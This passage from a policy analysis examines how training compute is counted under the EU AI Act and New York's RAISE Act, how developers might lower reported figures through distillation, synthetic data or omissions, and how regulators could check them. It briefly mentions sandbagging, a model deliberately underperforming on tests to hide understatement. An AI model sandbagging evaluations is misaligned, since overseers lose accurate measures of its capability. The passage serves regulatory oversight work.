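The count also depends on the distillation method. The teacher in this example used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 2 trillion tokens. If it instead supplied private soft labels for all 12 trillion pre-training tokens, its forward passes would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the student's pre-training. Those passes appear to count, because they directly affect the parameter updates.

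The European Commission also limits how far a reported figure can fall by treating everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A student with its own large pre-training run, like the one in the example, is probably a separate model. If the developer had instead cut the teacher down and retrained it briefly, the result would probably count as a version of the teacher, and so be over the threshold from the start.

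Many developers would distil models even if no law mentioned compute, because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. The guidelines apply regardless of a developer's motive, which a regulator would struggle to establish.

#### Publishing the synthetic data

The European Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, so publishing the teacher's 2 trillion tokens would lower the total from 1.14 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still over the threshold. If the total had been 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP, publishing them would have lowered it to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

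The model is the same either way. The annex does not specify when the data must become public, or whether the developer can exclude the compute used to generate discarded samples without publishing them.

Publishing the text gives it to competitors for free, which probably makes publication an unattractive way to avoid regulation, except for developers that already planned to publish.

Casper and colleagues worry about a larger version of this, in which a developer openly releases a half-finished base model so that it can leave the compute used to train that model out of its count. This would work under a rule that exempts all open resources, but not under the Commission's rule, because the compute behind reused weights counts whether or not the weights are public.

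#### Starting from existing weights

When a company starts from another developer's model, the European Commission's rule adds the compute used for the original training to the total. But if the modification uses no more than a third of the original compute, the company normally has no duties as a provider, however high the total is.

Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and applies the same reinforcement learning and synthetic data as in the example, using another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The modified model's cumulative compute is 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. But the modification took only about a quarter of the original compute, so the company would not normally become the provider. The duties for the original model stay with its developer, which may know nothing about the modified version.

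#### The risk of a rule change

A developer that relies on an exclusion for a model that takes months to train risks losing it before release, because the Commission can change its list of exclusions. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that uses a technique outside the current definition and plans its release without preparing for the extra duties. If the definition changes to include that technique between the start of training and the release, the provider will be unprepared for those duties.

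Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition creates incentives for designs that comply only technically, which could leave the Commission revising the rule repeatedly.

### Epoch AI's three issues

Regulators would have reason to worry about these techniques even if nobody used them to avoid a threshold. In an article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that compute metrics increasingly miss what makes models capable. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to capability. In the example above, pre-training, including attention, makes up 68% of the Commission's total. The article raises three issues.

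#### Some compute adds more capability

The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model run at a high effort setting. The score rises from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The writers estimate that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. They think the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

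The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and it has not published the training compute for either model, so the 10% is a guess. Some of the gain also comes from the extra compute o1-high uses to answer each question, rather than from training.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence, because the scores come from one model during its training. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

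In the worked example, reinforcement learning makes up 22% of the Commission's total but could account for most of the model's reasoning ability. The total cannot reflect this difference because it counts all operations equally. Weighting them would require knowing how much capability each kind adds, which Epoch AI concludes is still poorly understood.

The writers expected the problem to grow, because compute for reasoning training was increasing tenfold every three to five months while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast for long. If it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, and the supply of chips they share then limits further growth.

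#### Some compute goes uncounted

The second issue, which is closer to understatement, is that many rules leave out the compute used for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Epoch AI discusses all three, and each can take substantial compute.

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Its developers started it from half of BERT's layers, so the European Commission's rule on reused weights would add BERT's training compute to DistilBERT's count. That rule would not apply to a student model trained from scratch, which reuses none of its teacher's weights.

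Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, which the article calls relatively extreme. In the worked example the figure is 17%, and raising it to 25% would add 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The article also cites Kimi K2, whose developer used models to generate entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and scoring rubrics.

This criticism applies only partly to the EU rule. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the Commission's general rule probably covers generated environments too. The count still excludes the compute used to train teacher models and reward models.

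Epoch AI's database has the same gap, since its estimates include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation. Its method would give 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP for the example. Someone who compared that with a correct report of 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP could wrongly conclude that the developer had overstated its total.

#### Some capability takes no training compute

Finally, a model can do more when a developer gives it tools or more time to think. The article's examples are Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's models work with other software, and OpenAI's o3, which scores much higher with tools than without them. This limits training compute as a measure, but it doesn't make a reported figure too low, because even a perfect count would not reflect the tools.

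Google is one of the companies the thresholds affect, so its staff have an interest in showing that thresholds work badly. But the article does not propose abandoning them. It points out that developers allocate compute in advance, that others can audit it afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably still come from the largest budgets. It suggests research into better metrics, more evaluations, and rules for particular applications or whole organisations.

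A better counting rule could fix only the second issue. A regulator could start including teacher models' compute immediately, but it would have to decide how to divide that compute among the student models.

### New York's missing distillation clause

Under New York's original law, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law did not add the teacher's compute to the student's total.

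The amendments to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed both the distillation clause and the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended text of the Act confirms this.

If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the teacher would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train and would be a frontier model. Under the original clause, its student would also have been a frontier model, however small the student's own total. Under the amended law, the student's own total has to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The version trained on less data would fall below that threshold, at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP with synthetic data included and 8.4 × 10^25 without it. The definition does not mention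 synthetic data, so a developer could argue for the lower figure.

The amendments that opened the gap for distilled models also closed another by removing the cost requirement. The original New York law covered a large model only if it exceeded both a cost threshold and a compute threshold, so a developer could escape by staying below either. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger duties, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write text, which is expensive but takes no compute, or generate it with models, which is cheap but takes a lot.

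The amended law also makes understatement harder to detect, because it never requires developers to disclose training compute, even in the transparency report, which must cover the release date, languages, intended uses and several other matters. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at below 10^26 operations does not file a report. Civil penalties under that section reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer that miscounts faces none.

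### Who gains from a low figure

Reporting a lower count does very little to help the largest developers stay below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs that many operations in about three days. Two months of training on it would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer would have to leave out 95% of the total to get below the threshold. No defensible reading of the rule allows that.

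A low report changes the legal outcome only if the correct total is in a narrow range above the threshold. An error at the limit of the Commission's margin can bring the reported figure below the threshold only if the correct total is below 1.3 × 10^25. For a model with the example's mix of training, reporting pre-training alone can do so up to a correct total of about 1.6 × 10^25. Arranging the training differently can keep the figure below the threshold over a wider range of totals, because the teacher model can be any size.

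Even a developer in that range might only delay its duties. The Commission can designate a capable model regardless of its compute, and the duties apply retroactively if the developer concealed that the model had crossed the threshold.

The fines can take a larger share of turnover from smaller companies, because the maximum is never below €15 million. That is 15% of turnover for a developer with a turnover of €100 million, compared with a maximum of 3% for one above €500 million.

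A false report could also damage the developer's relationship with the AI Office, which expects providers to report proactively. A provider caught giving false figures could expect the Office to question its safety evaluations and incident reports. Large developers have more to lose because they have many models under supervision.

#### Developers just below the line

These arguments are much weaker for a developer whose first model is approaching 10^25 FLOP, because crossing the threshold brings many new duties at once. A company that already has a model over the threshold has built most of what those duties require, so it saves little by keeping another model under it.

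Such a developer can report a figure below the threshold without lying. In the example, leaving attention and rollout generation out of the estimate moves the model from 14% above the threshold to 1% below it. Few outsiders could detect a difference that small, and the developer could present the omissions as a simplification.

The standard formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute just below the threshold, and a fuller count probably puts it just above. Outsiders calculated both figures from the model's published dimensions; they are not totals that DeepSeek reported to a regulator. Nor are they evidence that DeepSeek chose the model's size with the threshold in mind.

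Nobody knows how many developers are in this position. Erben and colleagues forecast the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates range from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, partly because regulators could not assess so many models. The higher threshold would remove the incentive for the developer in the example but create one for developers ten times as large. Those companies can better afford to comply, so they would probably have less reason to avoid the duties.

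Erben and colleagues warn that a compute threshold may also discourage developers from using techniques that take a lot of compute now but could be useful later. A developer that lowers its count by finding a more efficient way to train has not understated its compute.

### Whether anyone has been caught

No regulator appears to have publicly found that a developer understated its training compute. Erben and colleagues treat under-reporting as a concern and discuss how to detect it, but give no example. They also found no evidence that developers commonly combine models to keep operations from counting toward a threshold.

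The closest thing to an example of a reported figure falling below a full count is DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for training V3, which left out the cost of training the teacher model, whose outputs were used to train V3. But DeepSeek did not submit that figure under a compute rule, and the European Commission's rule would have allowed the omission.

The lack of findings is only weak evidence that reports are accurate. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026 and keeps the data it obtains confidential. The American executive order that required reports on large training runs lasted less than 15 months. Few developers publish their training compute, and those that do often don't explain how they estimated it.

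## Checking a developer's figure from outside

Compute thresholds currently depend on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify a compute figure. Erben and colleagues describe several checks a regulator could make, ranging from ones that need only the released model to ones that need access to the chips.

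### Benchmark results

Training compute predicts a model's loss, and loss predicts its benchmark scores, so a regulator can estimate the compute from the scores. The regulator needs nothing from the developer except access to the model. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold.

A model's loss falls too slowly with training compute to reveal a modest understatement. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, training with twice the declared compute would make the loss only about 3.4% lower than expected, and training with ten times the declared compute would make it about 11% lower. Better data or a better model design can lower the loss by as much.

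A regulator that estimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute by comparing its test scores with Llama 3.1 405B's would have suspected a tenfold understatement, although the lower figure was right. Distilled models would raise the same false suspicion, because the Commission's rule doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. A developer can also hide a real understatement by making a model do worse on tests than it could, which is called sandbagging. An unexpectedly high score justifies asking how the developer trained the model, but it proves little by itself.

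### Comparing the two estimates

If the developer's documentation contains the inputs for both the architecture-based and the hardware-based estimates, a regulator can calculate and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but they accept that methods applied honestly can differ by a factor of two.

A gap of about tenfold can be innocent, as with the Commission's own figure for Model H, and mistakenly using DeepSeek-V3's total parameters would produce an 18-fold gap. The regulator should therefore ask for the inputs before accusing anyone. A threefold or fourfold gap is large enough to justify asking.

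The comparison catches mistakes that affect only one estimate, such as a wrong parameter count. It misses work that the developer left out of both estimates. A developer that invents its figures can also make the two estimates agree. Erben and colleagues concede that the method cannot detect such fraud, because the regulator never sees the hardware.

A report with one false number can also pass. In the earlier example, the developer that reported 9 trillion training tokens instead of 12 trillion declared 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If it reported its chip-hours and utilisation accurately, the hardware-based estimate would be only 1.19 times the declared figure, less than the factor of 1.4 by which the two methods differ on average.

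A regulator could also compare the utilisation that different developers claim. A developer that claims a much lower figure than its competitors may have chosen it to make its chip-hours fit a low compute total. But utilisation varies by a factor of two even between apparently genuine runs, so a difference of that size would be weak evidence of understatement.

### Energy use

Energy use is harder to misstate than a token count because a meter measures it and an electricity company bills for it. Erben and colleagues suggest inferring chip-hours from energy use, then estimating compute from the chip-hours as usual. Providers already have to document a model's energy consumption, and some companies also publish energy data in environmental reports.

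Suppose a developer reports that training on H100s took 8,000 megawatt-hours. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt per chip. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Dividing 8,000 megawatt-hours by 1 kilowatt gives 8 million chip-hours.
2. At the full 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips could perform 2.85 × 10^25 operations in that time.
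3. At 40% utilisation, they performed 1.14 × 10^25.

Both the power per chip and the utilisation are uncertain. An H100 alone is rated at 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling add to that, and 1,400 watts is a cautious upper figure for the total. The table uses the usual utilisation range of 30% to 50%.

| Power per chip | Chip-hours | Utilisation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kW | 5.7 million | 30% | 6.1 × 10^24 |
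| 1.0 kW | 8.0 million | 40% | 1.14 × 10^25 |
| 0.7 kW | 11.4 million | 50% | 2.03 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. If the developer had declared only its pre-training, at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, its declaration would be consistent with the energy figure. If the regulator knew the power per chip to within 5% and the utilisation to within a tenth of its value, the range would narrow to between 9.8 × 10^24 and 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP, and the declaration would fall outside it. But the regulator would probably have to get the utilisation from the developer.

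The energy figure must also cover the same work that the Commission counts. In the earlier example, experiments outside that count took almost as much computation as everything in it, so an electricity bill for the whole project could suggest nearly twice the correct total. Annex XI of the Act also allows a provider that does not know its energy use to estimate it from its computational resources. A regulator who calculated compute from that estimate would be relying on the developer's own compute data, so the result would not be an independent check.

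### Cloud providers' records

Companies that rent out chips record how many each customer rented, of what type, for how long and with what network connections, because they need this information for billing. A regulator that obtains these records doesn't have to rely on the developer's own account of its chip-hours.

Cloud records give an upper bound on training compute. If a developer's only cloud account shows 2 million H100-hours, those chips cannot have performed more than 7.1 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer did not use a faster number format or get compute elsewhere, its model is below the higher EU threshold.

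It is much harder to show that a figure is too low. Twenty million H100-hours at 40% utilisation come to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but a developer that declared 9 × 10^24 could reply that the other hours went to experiments and serving customers. That might well be true, since final training runs usually take only a small share of a large developer's compute.

Software can partly sort the hours by type of computing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work. The classifiers also do not help distinguish a final training run from an experiment, because both are training.

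The records are weakest where the developer owns the data centre, as Google and Meta do, because the regulator then has to ask the company it is examining for them. Jurisdiction is another obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage data as proof of compliance. Splitting a training run across sites or providers weakens some of these checks, because no single record covers the whole run.

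### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows that a figure is false can expose it even if the report's numbers are all consistent. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool for this, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* as a secure and confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. Members of the public and companies that build on the models have separate complaint channels. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues would extend the idea to staff at cloud companies.

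Whistleblowing is the only check whose effectiveness does not depend on the size of the understatement. It works best against deliberate false reporting, because somebody usually has to know both the true figure and the reported one. It does little about mistakes that nobody has noticed, or about training arranged so that the rule counts less of it, which involves no breach to report. It may also work less well for staff in the United States, because the EU's whistleblower directive may not protect them against an American employer.

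### Measuring power at the chips

In 2026, a researcher tested a more direct method of estimating a training job's FLOP without seeing its code or relying on the developer's claim. The test used a workstation with two Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. A monitoring program recorded the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was, and how much data passed between them.

The researcher ran 88 small training jobs that differed in model size, text length and batch size, and ran each one ten times. The researcher took the correct figure for each job from software that counted its operations. The researcher then calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the jobs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

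| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Simple formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Simple formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

Power alone did better than all three signals in the simple formula. This is encouraging, because a power meter is much easier to install than equipment that monitors memory or network traffic. But the estimates for some jobs were off by more than 20%.

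The researcher then tried to fool the estimator as a developer might, by changing the job without tampering with the readings or using more than twice the normal chip time. Limiting the chips' power had no effect, but unusual model designs and batch sizes did, and the strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% too low, which would make a true total of 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP look like 6.7 × 10^24. The neural network was the most accurate on honest jobs but also the easiest to fool.

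The monitoring program also recorded one job as four because of pauses during the run. Adding the four together would recover most of the total, but a verifier would first have to know that they belonged to the same model.

The experiment's setting was very different from a large cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips, more than 8,000 times as many as the experiment used, and each was roughly eight times as fast as a V100. The test jobs processed random tokens and never produced a useful model. They all used 16-bit arithmetic, so a verifier would need a new calibration for FP8 and would have to know which format the developer was using. The readings came from software on the machine being measured, which a real developer would control. The same person designed both the estimator and the attacks on it, a limitation the researcher acknowledges. The experiment shows that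 the approach is worth trying on modern hardware, but its error figures are weak evidence of how accurate it would be there.

### What is ready to use

Ansari rated 20 hardware-level measures for monitoring and controlling AI compute. Those most useful for checking a compute figure fall on both sides of the line between existing technology and research:

| Measure | Readiness in April 2026 | What it could add |
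|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Ready | An upper limit on compute |
| Workload classification | Ready where customers cooperate | Separates training from other work |
| Power monitoring of whole facilities | Ready for coarse detection | A rough number of chip-hours |
| Physical inspection | Ready | Confirms how many chips there are, and of what type |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development | A direct count of operations |
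| Attestation | Needs research and development | Signed evidence of what the chips ran |
| Proof of training | Needs research and development | Evidence that the declared steps produced the model |

Even the measures that are ready to use have gaps. No published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, and an outside observer cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

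Attestation relies on a sealed area of the chip that even the owner cannot read or alter. This area could sign a statement about a job without revealing the code, but Ansari found that the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. In a proof of training, the developer saves copies of the weights during training, and a verifier reruns parts of the run to check whether the results match the saved copies. This would cover the steps that changed the weights but not the generation of synthetic data, which the Commission also counts.

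Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations. Their readings are weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread. Pedersen and colleagues' utilisation tests suggest that existing counters may be enough when the developer cooperates.

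Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. They are more optimistic about monitoring known facilities, and consider a combination of inspectors, cameras, power measurements and chip-level controls technically sufficient, partly because inspectors could switch a facility off if doubts remained. A shutdown would enforce a ban, but it would not help a regulator find out how much compute a finished model took.

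They expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first method to fail as the amount of compute that matters falls. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, about 3,300 H100s could perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in 90 days. At 1 kilowatt each, they would draw 3.3 megawatts, so satellites might miss the building that housed them. The revoked American executive order required companies to report clusters only above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

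Ownership records are also incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. These gaps are a serious problem for a treaty between rival states but matter less for the AI Act, because a provider has to put its model on the market, and the AI Office can start from the models that Europeans can buy.

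### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's enforcement powers, as 高 lists them, do not include inspecting data centres, so the Office would have to check a compute figure mainly from records. It could redo the whole estimate if it asked for and received training logs, chip-hours and measured utilisation for each stage, energy readings, the number of synthetic tokens, and the size of the model that generated them.

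The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the topics in the EU's requests to AI developers, including protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention training compute, though the requests may have covered it. Uuk's summary of the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic does not mention compute either. No request or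 case about a compute figure appears to have become public by early December.

Staffing limits how many figures the Office can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. If tens of models are above the threshold, the unit could plausibly review the documents for each of them, but it could not also reconstruct the training of every model declared to be below it. The unit would have to choose which of those to reconstruct, perhaps starting with strong models whose declared totals are between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

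### How large an understatement each check could detect

The following are rough estimates of how far a developer would have to understate its training compute before a check gave a regulator good reason to doubt the declared figure.

| Check | Detectable shortfall | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | About 90% | A comparison model with similar data and methods |
| Two estimates, with assumed utilisation | More than 50% | One of the estimates being accurate |
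| Two estimates, with full logs | About 20% | Genuine logs |
| Energy, with typical values | Nearly 50% | Energy data for the right work |
| Energy, with measured values | About 15% | Accurate power and utilisation |
| Power readings at the chips | About 40% | The two-chip results holding on a large cluster |
| Cloud records | No reliable minimum | Knowing what each job was for |
| Whistleblowers | Any size | Someone knowing and coming forward |

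The 20% figure for full logs allows for ordinary idle time and lost work, which made the estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ by 9% to 17%.

For a model just over the threshold, a much smaller shortfall can change the legal outcome. In the earlier example, the false token count lowered the total by 16%, and reporting only pre-training lowered it by 37%. Checks based on benchmarks, typical energy values or assumed utilisation would probably miss both. Good internal records would expose the larger shortfall and might expose the smaller one.

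Leaving out the synthetic data lowered the total by only 11%, which is within the margin of error of every numerical check. It would work better for the AI Office to ask the developer directly whether it trained on private synthetic data, how many tokens it generated and with which model. The developer would then have to disclose the omission or give a false answer in writing.
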